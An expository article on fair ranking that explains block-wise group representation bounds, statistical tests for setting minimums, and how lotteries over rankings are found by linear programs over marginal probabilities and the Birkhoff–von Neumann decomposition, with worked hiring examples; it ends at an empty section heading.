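# Group representation bounds on blocks of ranking positions, and their reduction to linear programs over marginal probabilities

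## Rankings, groups and lotteries over rankings

A group representation bound sets a minimum or maximum number of members of a group in a given stretch of a ranking. For example, a recruiter might search a database for an electrician and get back a hundred candidates, ten to a page. Bounds might require every page to include at least three women and at most seven. The candidates are called items, the places in the list are positions (1 is the top), and each page is a block of consecutive positions. Items could also be products or news stories.

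Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, so searching every order for the best one that obeys such bounds soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Computer scientists instead choose the probability that each candidate lands in each position. The bounds then become linear conditions on those probabilities, which a standard method called linear programming can handle quickly. However, these conditions only ensure that the bounds hold on average, so the single ranking the recruiter sees may violate them.

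### Skew in ranked lists of candidates

Why would anyone want such bounds? Mostly because ranked lists of people often come out lopsided. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, measured this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A recommender there compares the text of a job advert with the text of each CV and shows recruiters the 100 best matches before they start searching for themselves. Over 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, Kaya and Bogers took the rate at which women with a CV online made it onto these lists and divided it by the same rate for men. Parity would be 1. The average was 0.642. Near the top of the lists it was a little better, 0.699. When recruiters ignored the list and searched by hand, the ratio among the people they contacted was 0.813, and when they looked at the list first and then searched, it was 0.854. (Recruiters chose for themselves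 which jobs to handle which way, so the last two figures are not a clean comparison.)

The ratio of 0.642 does not show that the recommender scored equally qualified women lower, because the baseline was every CV online, not the people who could do the job. Men own 81.3% of the CVs in the electrician category, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if the matching were faultless. Kaya and Bogers also compared men and women within job categories, but only for the candidates whom recruiters contacted. Women were over-represented in 13 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, but 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. So the mix of occupations is probably not the whole explanation. Many of the gender labels are guesses from first names, but the trends remained when Kaya and Bogers kept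 only the people who had stated their gender.

Skew can also favour women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models score paired résumés for real US job postings, using 48,048 paired postings per model to test for gender gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no gap or favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. A rule that only guaranteed women a minimum number of positions would not correct a gap in their favour, which is one reason to set upper bounds as well as lower ones.

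Group representation bounds apply to the ranking itself, regardless of what caused any imbalance in it. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, point out that the scores behind a ranking can reflect societal bias and always contain some estimation error, which moves some people up and others down. They add that skewed results can change how users see a whole group.

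### A ranking as a table of zeros and ones

Four candidates are enough to show how the mathematics works. Group A consists of a1, with utility 10, and a2, with utility 2. Group B consists of b1, with utility 8, and b2, with utility 4. Utility here means the estimated worth of an item to whoever is searching. There are four positions in two blocks, positions 1 and 2 and then positions 3 and 4, and each block must hold exactly one member of each group. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 satisfy this requirement. One of them is a1, b1, b2, a2:

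| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entry R(i, t), in the row of item i and the column of position t, is 1 if the item is at that position and 0 otherwise. Every column must sum to 1 because a position holds exactly one item. Every row must sum to at most 1 because an item cannot appear twice, and here to exactly 1 because there are as many positions as items. Any table of zeros and ones that obeys these rules is a ranking. The number of a group's members in a block is the sum of their entries in the block's columns. In the example, the entries for a1 and a2 in the first two columns sum to 1, as required.

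People look harder at the top of a list than at the bottom, so an item's contribution depends on where it stands. The usual way to express this is to multiply its utility by a position discount v(t), a weight that shrinks down the list. The standard choice is

v(t) = 1/log₂(1 + t),

which gives 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431 for the first four positions. The utility of a ranking is the sum of u(i) × v(t) × R(i, t) over all items and positions, where u(i) is the utility of item i. For the order a1, b1, b2, a2 this comes to

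10 × 1 + 8 × 0.631 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.431 ≈ 17.91.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) prove in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that sorting by expected worth always maximises utility. If an item is ranked above one with higher utility, swapping them changes the total by the difference in their utilities times the difference in the two positions' discounts, which is never negative. For example, putting b1 above a1 lowers the total utility by (10 − 8) × (1 − 0.631) ≈ 0.74, to 17.17.

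In this example the bounds don't lower the ranking's value, because the sorted order happens to satisfy them. If a2 were worth 9 instead of 2, the sorted order would start with a1, a2 and fill the first block with group A. The best order within the bounds would then be a1, b1, a2, b2, worth about 0.13 less than the sorted order's 21.40.

The logarithm is a convention taken from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search quality. Singh and colleagues also list alternatives such as 1/t, or equal weight for the first few positions and none for the rest. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, note that a platform could instead use the share of its own users who look at each position. The choice matters when someone reports that a bound reduces utility only slightly. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that under the logarithmic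 discount, the normalised score, which is a ranking's utility divided by the best possible, tends to 1 for every ranking method as the list grows. A small percentage loss is therefore weaker evidence that a bound does little harm when the list is very long.

### Lotteries and near-equal candidates

Sorting turns small differences in relevance into large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims give an example with six applicants for a software job, where relevance is the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting puts all three men on top. With the logarithmic discount, the men's positions have an average weight of 0.71 and the women's 0.39. An average gap of 0.03 in relevance thus becomes a gap of 0.32 in exposure. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss of exposure at 30%,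 but the women's average is about 45% lower than the men's.

A fixed order cannot treat two practically equal people equally, because one of them has to rank higher. Gorantla and colleagues describe two candidates from the same group whose scores differ very slightly. The same candidate ranks lower in every search, and bounds on group representation don't help that person.

A lottery over rankings does help. It gives each possible ranking a probability, and the system draws one ranking for each search. Suppose a platform considers a1 and b1 too close to rank, so it chooses with equal probability between the orders a1, b1, b2, a2 and b1, a1, b2, a2. Then a1 and b1 each get an average discount of (1 + 0.631)/2 ≈ 0.815. Average utility falls from 17.91 to 17.54.

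A lottery over rankings can favor one candidate over another. Singh and colleagues start from a principle about uncertain merit: if A is at least as good as B with some probability, then A should do at least as well as B with at least that probability. In their example, two job applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The difference is weak evidence that the first is better, so the probability of being the better candidate might be 55% for the first and 45% for the second. The principle then requires a lottery that ranks the first applicant higher 55% of the time. A fixed ranking would put the first applicant ahead every time, as if the slightly higher average made them certain to be better.

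For the six applicants, Singh and Joachims computed the best lottery that gives men and women equal average exposure. It mixes just two rankings and lowers utility by only about 0.4%. However, they acknowledge that the same constraint would have produced the same lottery if the women's relevance had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and employers would then have found an unsuitable candidate in roughly every second position. Bounds on the number of people from each group have the same weakness, because they don't take utility into account.

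A more basic objection is that if two equal candidates want one job and a coin decides, the procedure treats them alike before the toss, but afterwards only one has the job. Singh and colleagues concede this, and also that an outsider can hardly verify that a one-off decision was random, though statistics over many searches would show it. They reply that fixed rules are no better here. An employer who prefers a grade average of 3.91 to one of 3.90 is also breaking a tie more or less at random, but with a rule that is easier to defend. This reply is persuasive for search pages, where the same candidates come up repeatedly and the luck evens out, but less so for a shortlist drawn up once. Even on search pages, the luck may even out only across recruiters, because Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a person who repeats a search sees the same order.

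### Linear programs and their corners

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of variables subject to a list of linear equations and inequalities. A point that satisfies them all is feasible, and the feasible region is the set of all such points.

Let x be the probability that a1 takes the top position and y the probability that b1 takes it. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1, so the feasible points (x, y) form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average utility of the top position is 10x + 8y. Points with equal average utility lie on parallel straight lines, and if one slides such a line outwards, it last touches the triangle at (1, 0), where a1 always comes first. Goemans (2017) explains in *Linear Programming and Polyhedral Combinatorics* that, in any number of dimensions, a linear program over a bounded region with at least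 one feasible point always has an optimal solution at a corner. Other points may also be optimal. For example, if a1 and b1 had equal utility, the whole edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be optimal.

A region is integral if all its corners have whole-number coordinates, as this triangle's do. Each corner represents a decision to put a1, b1 or neither on top. Every other point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so it represents a lottery over those decisions. For example, the point (½, ½) is a coin toss between a1 and b1.

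Some regions have corners with fractional coordinates. Suppose the recruiter has two hours for interviews, a1's interview takes two hours and b1's takes one, and let x and y now be the probabilities of interviewing a1 and b1. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the time limit is 2x + y ≤ 2. This limit cuts the top right corner off the unit square, leaving a region with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, 1) and (0, 1). If interviewing a1 is worth 3 and interviewing b1 is worth 2, the best corner is (½, 1), with a value of 3.5, which means always interviewing b1 and interviewing a1 half the time.

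But no lottery over schedules that fit into two hours has those probabilities. Since b1 is interviewed every time, any draw that includes a1 takes three hours and breaks the limit. This happens in half of the draws, and the average is two hours only because the other half take one hour. The best schedule that fits is a1 alone, with a value of 3.

Rankings without group bounds do not have this problem. If the entries of the four-by-four table can be any numbers from 0 to 1, as long as every row and column sums to 1, the possible tables form a region. Goemans proves that every corner of this region is a table of zeros and ones, and so a ranking. The entries at a corner solve a system of linear equations, and fractions can enter only through division by the system's determinant (a single number computed from its coefficients). For row and column sums, that determinant is always 1 or −1 once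 a redundant equation is dropped. Group bounds add more inequalities, and any of them may create a fractional corner, as the two-hour limit did in the square.

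## How bounds on a group's share of a block are defined

To bound groups in a ranking, a platform fills in two tables of whole numbers, L and U. Each has a row for every block and a column for every group. L(j, l) is the smallest number of members of group l that block j may contain, and U(j, l) is the largest. A ranking R meets the bounds if, for every block j and every group l,

L(j, l) ≤ Σ R(i, t) ≤ U(j, l),

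where the sum adds up the ranking's table entries R(i, t) for all items i in group l and all positions t in block j.

Gorantla and colleagues use this form. Their blocks don't overlap but can differ in size, so a platform could have a first screen of five results followed by pages of ten. The recruiter who wants three to seven women on every page of ten sets L = 3 and U = 7 for women in every block. If women and men are the only groups, the same bounds hold for men, because a page of ten with three to seven women also has three to seven men. A group with L = 0 and U equal to the block's size is unrestricted in that block. Groups can overlap, which makes some versions of the problem much harder, but in what follows every item belongs to exactly one group.

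### Equal and proportional shares of a page of ten

There are two common ways to fill in the tables. For equal representation, the platform divides the block size by the number of groups. For proportional representation, it multiplies the block size by the group's share of the pool. Either way, it rounds the result down to get L and up to get U.

| Setting | Exact share of a page of ten | L | U |
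|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, two groups | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal, three groups | 3.33 | 3 | 4 |
| Equal, four groups | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional, group with 37% of the pool | 3.7 | 3 | 4 |
| Proportional, group with 8% of the pool | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Without rounding, many targets would be impossible to meet. For example, a 50% target for three positions would require one and a half people (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs*).

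With pages of ten, though, rounding sets the minimum to zero for any group that makes up less than a tenth of the pool. Suppose a pool of 1,000 people includes 80 from one group, and the platform shows the top 100. The group's exact share would be eight people, but a ranking could leave the group out of all ten pages and still count as proportional.

### When some ranking can meet the bounds

Some tables are impossible to satisfy. To find out which, take a ranking that meets the bounds and let c(j, l) be the number of members of group l in block j. These whole numbers must satisfy three conditions:

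- Each c(j, l) lies between L(j, l) and U(j, l).
- Within each block, the numbers for all groups add up to the number of positions in the block.
- For each group, the numbers for all blocks add up to no more than the size of the group.

Conversely, any whole numbers that satisfy the three conditions give a ranking. The platform puts any c(1, l) members of each group l into the first block, any c(2, l) of those left into the second, and so on. The second condition ensures that every position is filled, and the third ensures that no group runs out. So whether the bounds can be met depends only on the sizes of the groups and blocks, not on anyone's utility.

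Take 24 candidates, of whom 12 belong to group A, 8 to group B and 4 to group C, and two pages of ten. Proportional representation requires exactly five members of A on each page, three or four of B, and one or two of C. These numbers work:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Page 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Used | 10 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 20 |

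Equal representation is impossible with the same candidates because it requires at least three members of C on each page, six in all, and C has only four.

Adding up the minimums doesn't catch every impossible case, because a maximum for one group can act as a minimum for another. Suppose a platform sets no minimum for women, so the women's column of L is all zeros, but allows at most seven men on each page of ten. Every page then needs at least three women. If the platform has ten pages to fill from a pool with 25 women and plenty of men, it needs 30 women and is five short.

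Proportional bounds never fail in this way if the groups are disjoint and cover the pool. The exact shares (5, 3.33 and 1.67 on both pages in the example) satisfy all three conditions, except that they aren't whole numbers. The conditions involve only row totals, column totals and limits on single entries, so by the determinant argument from the previous section, whole numbers can satisfy them if fractions can.

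### One shortlist, separate pages or every prefix

The simplest alternative to bounding pages is to bound only the top k positions as a single set. This suits a recruiter who will interview only the first five people. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026), a paper on merging several rankings into one, includes an algorithm for this case, on the grounds that places are often limited and only the top of the list matters.

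The strictest common choice is to bound every prefix, meaning the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, define the problem this way, with a minimum and a maximum for each group at each length. (The vocabulary is a trap here. In *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026), "block-k-fairness" limits several prefixes, not separate blocks.)

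A ranking can meet a page's bounds and still break a prefix bound inside the page. If the four candidates from the previous section share a single page that must contain two members of each group, the order a1, a2, b1, b2 meets that requirement. But if the top two positions must also include one member of each group, the order fails, because a1 and a2 both belong to group A. Similarly, if only page totals are bounded, a page of ten with five men followed by five women would count as perfectly equal.

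Making the blocks smaller to fix this can weaken the bounds, because they are rounded to whole numbers. Aledo and colleagues point out that a 50% target for a block of one position rounds to a minimum of zero and a maximum of one, so every member of one group could come before every member of the other. The problem is milder with blocks of three. Each must hold one or two members of a group, so the same group could have two in every block and take 20 of the first 30 positions. The rounding errors add up across blocks, whereas a 50% target for each prefix would limit the group to 15 of the 30.

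Prefix bounds that set only minimums can allow a group to be missing from later pages. Suppose at least 30% of every prefix must be women, with the required number rounded down. A list of 100 with women in the first 30 positions and men in the other 70 meets this requirement, although its last seven pages contain no women. Adding maximums for the prefixes or a minimum for each page would prevent this.

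Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, argue that the lower positions matter because the rest of the list should still be balanced if the top candidates drop out, perhaps to take other jobs. They therefore bound a group's share of every run of k consecutive positions, which is stricter than bounding its share of separate pages. For example, if women hold positions 1 to 3 on page one and 18 to 20 on page two, each page has its three women, but the 14 positions in between are all held by men.

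So separate pages are not obviously the fairest choice, but they make sense where users see one page at a time. They also allow efficient algorithms, which is why Gorantla and colleagues say they chose this form in their 2023 paper.

### Approximating prefix bounds with blocks of two

For two groups and a target of half, blocks of two reproduce the prefix bounds exactly. If each block (positions 1 and 2, positions 3 and 4, and so on) holds one member of each group, every prefix is as balanced as it can be. Blocks of two can give much looser bounds for other targets. For example, a 30% share of two positions is 0.6, which rounds down to a minimum of zero and up to a maximum of one, so the group could get anything from none of the list to half of it.

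The 2023 paper by Gorantla and colleagues proves that bounds on blocks of two positions can always be chosen so that any ranking that meets them violates the prefix bounds by at most one item. The construction takes a ranking that already meets the prefix bounds and, for each block, sets each group's L and U to the number of its members in that block.

Any ranking that meets these block bounds has the same number of members of each group as the original in the top 2, the top 4, the top 6 and so on. At an odd position such as 7, the two rankings have the same counts for the first six positions and can differ only in which group holds the seventh, so each group's count differs by at most one. Since the original meets the prefix bounds, the other ranking misses them by at most one item.

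For example, suppose that women must make up 30% of every prefix of a ten-person list, rounded down for the minimum and up for the maximum. A ranking with women at positions 4, 7 and 10 satisfies this. Its five consecutive pairs of positions contain 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 women, and these counts become the bounds for the pairs. A ranking with women at positions 3, 8 and 9 has the same counts, so it meets these bounds, but its top seven positions include only one woman, and the prefix bound requires two.

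One missing person matters much more in the top seven, where the minimum is two, than in the top 47 of a longer list, where it would be 14. The error also grows with block size. If the platform copied the counts for pages of ten instead of pairs, the prefix counts could be off by up to five, as when five men followed by five women replace five women followed by five men.

The more serious limitation is that the bounds come from one particular ranking, which must meet the prefix bounds and be found before the construction can begin. Because L equals U, the construction also rules out many other rankings that meet the prefix bounds. In the example, a list with women at positions 1, 5 and 8 satisfies every prefix bound, but the copied bounds forbid it because they allow no women in the first pair. Even if the best candidate is a woman, she can't be in the top two. The proof shows that block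 bounds can keep a ranking close to the prefix bounds, but it doesn't limit how much utility the platform loses by using them.

### Minimums from a statistical test

Where should the numbers come from? One answer is a statistical test, which Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, use to turn a target share into minimums for every prefix. The user names one protected group and a target share p. The test then imagines that a coin decides, for each position, whether the next person comes from the protected group, with probability p of heads. Let F(x; k, p) be the probability of x heads or fewer in k tosses. If the top k positions contain x protected people, they pass when

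F(x; k, p) > α,

where α is a threshold, usually 0.1. The smallest x that passes is the minimum for the top k.

With a target of half, three tosses give no heads with probability 1/8, or 0.125. This is above 0.1, so the top three may contain no protected people. For four tosses the probability is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the top four must contain at least one protected person. The same calculation gives a minimum of two in the top 7 and three in both the top 9 and the top 10.

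For a page of ten and a target of half, the minimum is three women rather than five, because ten coin tosses give three heads or fewer 17% of the time, which isn't unusual. If the platform applies the same test to men, it gets a maximum of seven women, which completes the recruiter's bounds of three to seven.

However, the test is much weaker when the platform applies it to each page separately. A list of 100 with exactly three women on each of its ten pages would pass on every page. But the same test on the whole list requires 44 women, and this list has 30.

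Zehlike and colleagues tried the idea on searches from January 2017 on XING, a jobs site used mostly in German-speaking countries. The first ten results for "economist" were one woman followed by nine men. The first ten for "copywriter" also had one woman, in seventh place, and the first ten for "market research analyst" had two men. With a target of 40% for the less common gender, the top 5 must include at least one person of that gender and the top 9 at least two. The copywriter list fails at position 5 and the economist list at position 9, while the analyst list passes. With a target of 50%, the analyst list would also fail.

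Each additional prefix tested is another chance to reject a ranking that did come from fair coin tosses. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the threshold for each test until only 10% of such rankings fail any test. For a list of 100 and a target of half, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.0207, which weakens the guarantee for the group. The first protected person then has to appear by position 6 instead of position 4, and the minimum for the top 10 drops from three to two.

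Their algorithm builds the list from the top down. It takes the best remaining protected person whenever the minimum requires one, and otherwise the best remaining person from either group. If the protected group runs out, the tail of the list may miss the minimums even though the top meets them. A list whose tail misses them fails the (L, U) definition, which requires the bounds to hold in every block.

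With more than one protected group, separate tests can conflict. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, give an example with ten credit applicants, where young white applicants and old black applicants each have a target of 30%. Each group must then have someone in the top seven. Correcting the list for the young white applicants alone moves one of them up to position 7 and pushes the old black applicant down from 9 to 10. Merging the two groups doesn't solve the problem, because one group can then supply nearly all the protected people near the top. The 2022 version therefore tests all the groups together, with a many-sided die in place of the coin. A table of bounds also covers every group at once, so it avoids the conflict between separate corrections. But if its entries come from separate tests, the chance that a fair ranking fails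 at least one of them is not controlled.

### Correcting the test for a small pool

Modelling selection as coin tosses also ignores the way the pool runs down. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses draws without replacement from the actual pool. Its example is a conference with ten applicants, three of them protected. The first draw picks a protected applicant with probability 3/10. Once the organisers have admitted one person from each group, two of the remaining eight are protected, so the probability falls to 1/4, whereas with coin tosses it would stay at 3/10.

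Draws without replacement stay closer to the average than coin tosses do, so the same threshold gives a higher minimum. Suppose a company shortlists ten of 20 applicants, half of whom are protected. The probability that three or fewer of the ten are protected is 17.2% with coin tosses but only 8.9% with draws from the pool. With a threshold of 10%, the minimum therefore rises from three to four. The two models differ noticeably once the list covers more than about 10% of the pool, so the coin-toss model is good enough for the first page of a web search but not for a shortlist of 30 from 50 applicants.

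Cartier van Dissel and colleagues compared the two models on three groups of students at an elite university, ranked by grade average. They scored each ranking by the probability that a random order would look at least as skewed, and counted any score below 10% as unfair. In a cohort of 56, where 58% of the students came from poorer backgrounds, those students ranked too low and the score was 4.11%. This ranking also failed under the coin model, though less decisively. In a second cohort, where 32% came from poorer backgrounds, the scores were above 70% under both models. In the third, women ranked so high that the bottom 30% or so of the list was all men. The score was 1.68%, but the ranking passed under the coin model.

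The third result also shows that a failed test proves little about whether a ranking is biased. The university ranked these students by their grades, and the women may have had better ones. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues state that they assume group membership should not influence position, and that their model ignores the underlying scores.

Drawing at random from the pool also makes the pool's own proportions the target. Giving protected people extra weight in each draw raises that target. If 30% of the pool is protected and the target is half, each protected person must be 2.33 times as likely to be picked as each other person. The first draw then has a 50% chance of picking a protected person, but the share among those picked falls towards 30% as the list gets longer. Choosing the group for each position with a fair coin flip would keep the share at about half until the protected group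 ran out, at around position 60 in a list of 100, and everyone below that would come from the other group.

### The bounds as an input

Someone has to choose the target share that a statistical test turns into whole numbers. Zehlike and colleagues expect the target to come from a law or a voluntary commitment, such as Spain's requirement that at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts be women, or the US goal that 12% of federal agencies' workers be people with disabilities. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring rates, can also be written as bounds. Zehlike and colleagues add that their algorithm cannot determine whether a skewed ranking is justified, so the user has to know that it isn't.

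Celis and colleagues likewise take the bounds as given, because fairness can mean different things in different settings. They note that the same kind of bounds could make a search for "jaguar" return both cars and animals. The definition gives no reason to prefer one table of bounds over another. A table with U = 0 for women on the first page is as valid an input as one with L = 3, and the same algorithms would find the best ranking under either.

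## From rankings to a linear program over marginal probabilities

Let p(R) be the probability that a lottery gives to ranking R. With 100 candidates and 20 positions there are about 1.3 × 10³⁹ of these probabilities, far too many to write down. The marginal matrix D is a much smaller table. Its entry D(i, t) is the probability that item i lands at position t:

D(i, t) = Σ p(R) × R(i, t),

where the sum runs over all rankings. Since R(i, t) is either 0 or 1, the sum collects the probabilities of the rankings that put i at t. For example, a coin toss between the orders a1, b1, b2, a2 and b1, a1, b2, a2 has this matrix:

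| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Average counts and average utility

In a single ranking, the number of group l's members in block j is the sum of R(i, t) over the group's items and the block's positions. The average over the lottery weights each ranking's count by its probability:

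Σ p(R) × [Σ R(i, t)] = Σ [Σ p(R) × R(i, t)] = Σ D(i, t).

On the left, the inner sum counts group members within one ranking, and the outer sum runs over the rankings. The middle expression swaps the order of summation, so its inner sum runs over the rankings and is D(i, t) by definition. The average count is therefore the sum of the marginals over the group's items and the block's positions. In the coin toss, the average number of members of group A in the first block is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.

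The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not its terms depend on each other. The calculation therefore holds even though candidates' positions are never independent, since if a1 is on top then b1 isn't.

If every ranking in a lottery meets the bounds, then so does the average count:

L(j, l) ≤ Σ D(i, t) ≤ U(j, l).

This is a linear condition on the entries of D. D can satisfy it even when individual rankings violate the bounds, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject. For example, a lottery that shows ten women on the first page half the time and ten men the other half averages five women, but no recruiter sees a balanced page.

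The same change of order works for utility. The average utility of a lottery is

Σ u(i) × v(t) × D(i, t),

which for the coin toss gives 17.54, as before, without going through the rankings one by one. Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, derive the same formula and stress its practical importance, since it lets an algorithm optimise the matrix directly.

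The formula requires each item's contribution to depend only on its own utility and position. If a recruiter gains less from a second candidate with the same skills as the first, the value of a page depends on which candidates appear together, which D doesn't record. Gorantla and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### The whole program

A platform may also want to protect individual candidates. Gorantla and colleagues do this with individual bounds, which require item i to appear in block j with probability at least C(i, j) and at most A(i, j). An item can't hold two positions in one ranking, so this probability is the sum of the item's marginals over the block's positions. When utilities are uncertain, Gorantla and colleagues suggest setting C(i, j) in proportion to the probability that item i truly belongs in block j.

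A fixed ranking can rarely meet individual bounds. If eleven people must each have at least a 5% chance of appearing on a first page with ten positions, any single ranking leaves somebody out, so only a lottery over rankings can meet these bounds.

The complete linear program looks for the matrix D that maximises

Σ u(i) × v(t) × D(i, t)

subject to these conditions:

1. For every position t, the entries D(i, t) of all items sum to 1.
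2. For every item i, the entries D(i, t) over all positions sum to at most 1.
3. For every block j and group l, L(j, l) ≤ Σ D(i, t) ≤ U(j, l), summing over the group's items and the block's positions.
4. For every item i and block j, C(i, j) ≤ Σ D(i, t) ≤ A(i, j), summing over the block's positions.
5. No entry is negative.

Conditions 1 and 2 are the rules for a ranking from the first section, except that the entries no longer have to be zeros and ones. If they did, the problem would not be a linear program.

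In the running example, each of the two blocks must hold one member of each group. With no individual bounds, the program returns the sorted order a1, b1, b2, a2, which already satisfies everything. The result changes if the platform also guarantees every candidate a minimum chance of being in the first block:

| Guaranteed chance of being in the first block | Chance for a1 and b1 | Chance for a2 and b2 | Average utility |
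|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 17.91 |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 17.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 16.68 |

Four candidates share two positions, so no guarantee above 50% is possible. The 50% guarantee lowers average utility by about 7%, and the group bounds cause none of that loss.

Singh and Joachims set up their 2018 program in the same way but allow any fairness condition of the form fᵀDg = h, where f gives each item a weight, g gives each position a weight, and h is a fixed number. If the members of one group and the positions of one block have weight 1, and everything else has weight 0, the left side is that group's average count in the block. If g holds the position discounts, the left side is the group's exposure.

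### Two thousand variables

For 100 candidates and 20 positions, D has 2,000 entries. With two pages of ten and two groups, the program has 20 equations for the positions, 100 inequalities for the items, 8 for the group bounds and at most 400 for the individual bounds. It also requires every entry to be nonnegative. Standard software routinely solves linear programs of this size, and the time it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of items and positions.

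The program is still too large for some uses. If a platform ranks all its items, the number of variables is the square of the number of items, so 1,000 items need a million variables. Dinh and colleagues argue that this becomes prohibitive when a system has to solve the program repeatedly while it learns to predict relevance. Size matters less for a recruiter's search, where a platform can first narrow the pool to a few hundred people and then solve the program once.

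### From the matrix back to a lottery

The program returns probabilities, but the recruiter needs a ranking. Drawing each candidate's position separately doesn't work because two candidates can land at the same position. Budish, Che and colleagues give an example with three people and three objects in *Implementing Random Assignments*. If the objects are positions, the first person is at position 1 or 2, the second at 2 or 3, and the third at 1 or 3, each with probability one half. Three separate coin tosses have eight outcomes, and in six of them two people share a position. The draws have to be coordinated so that the three people take either positions 1, 2 and 3, in that order, or positions 2, 3 and 1.

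The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such coordination is always possible. It applies to any square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column sums to 1, and it says that the table is a weighted average of rankings. The weights are the probabilities of a lottery. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives a procedure for finding them:

1. Find a ranking that uses only positive entries of the table, with one entry in each row and each column.
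2. Take the smallest of those entries as the ranking's probability.
3. Subtract that probability from each of the entries the ranking uses.
4. Repeat with what is left until the table is empty.

When every candidate has a guaranteed 25% chance of being in the first block, the program returns this matrix:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
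| a2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The order a1, b1, b2, a2 uses the entries 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The smallest is 0.5, so this order gets probability 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each of these entries leaves a1 and b1 with 0.25 at each of positions 1 and 3, and a2 and b2 with 0.25 at each of positions 2 and 4. The order a1, b2, b1, a2 fits these entries and gets probability 0.25. The only ranking left is b1, a2, a1, b2, which gets the remaining 0.25. The platform therefore shows the sorted order in half of all searches and each of the other two orders in a quarter.

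The procedure cannot get stuck with entries left over but no ranking that fits them, because each subtraction lowers every row sum and every column sum by the same amount. Suppose these sums have all fallen to s. Any k candidates then have a total of k × s left in their rows. Each column sums to only s, so this total must be spread over at least k columns, and the k candidates therefore have at least k positions open to them between them. By Hall's theorem, every candidate can then get a different position. An algorithm can find these positions by placing candidates one at a time. If a candidate's possible positions are all taken, the algorithm moves the holder of one of them to another position, which may mean moving a third candidate, and so on until a move ends at a free position.

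Each round sets at least one entry of the table to zero, so the procedure for n items and n positions ends after at most n² rounds. In fact, (n − 1)² + 1 rankings always suffice, because the region of all such tables has (n − 1)² dimensions, and any point in a region of d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners. For six job applicants the limit is 26, although the equal-exposure lottery that Singh and Joachims found for their six needs only two. For a full ranking of 100 candidates the limit is 9,802. *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) notes that finding the decomposition with the fewest rankings is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. But a platform has little need for the shortest list, since it draws only one ranking per search.

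Most searches have more candidates than positions, so the table isn't square. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025), a paper on dividing goods, includes a version of the theorem for this case. It can be derived from the square version by adding invisible positions. With 100 candidates and 20 real positions, the platform adds 80 invisible ones and spreads each candidate's leftover probability evenly over them. The leftovers total 80, so each added column sums to 1 and the square version applies. According to Gorantla and colleagues, the decomposition in this setting needs at most as many rankings as the original table has entries, here 2,000.

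Singh and Joachims solve the linear program, decompose the resulting matrix into rankings with probabilities, draw one ranking according to those probabilities and show it to the user. The decomposition takes polynomial time, but Dinh and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation for long lists. They avoid it by moving fairness from the constraints into the objective, so their system trades fairness off against utility and no longer enforces it exactly.

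### What the program guarantees

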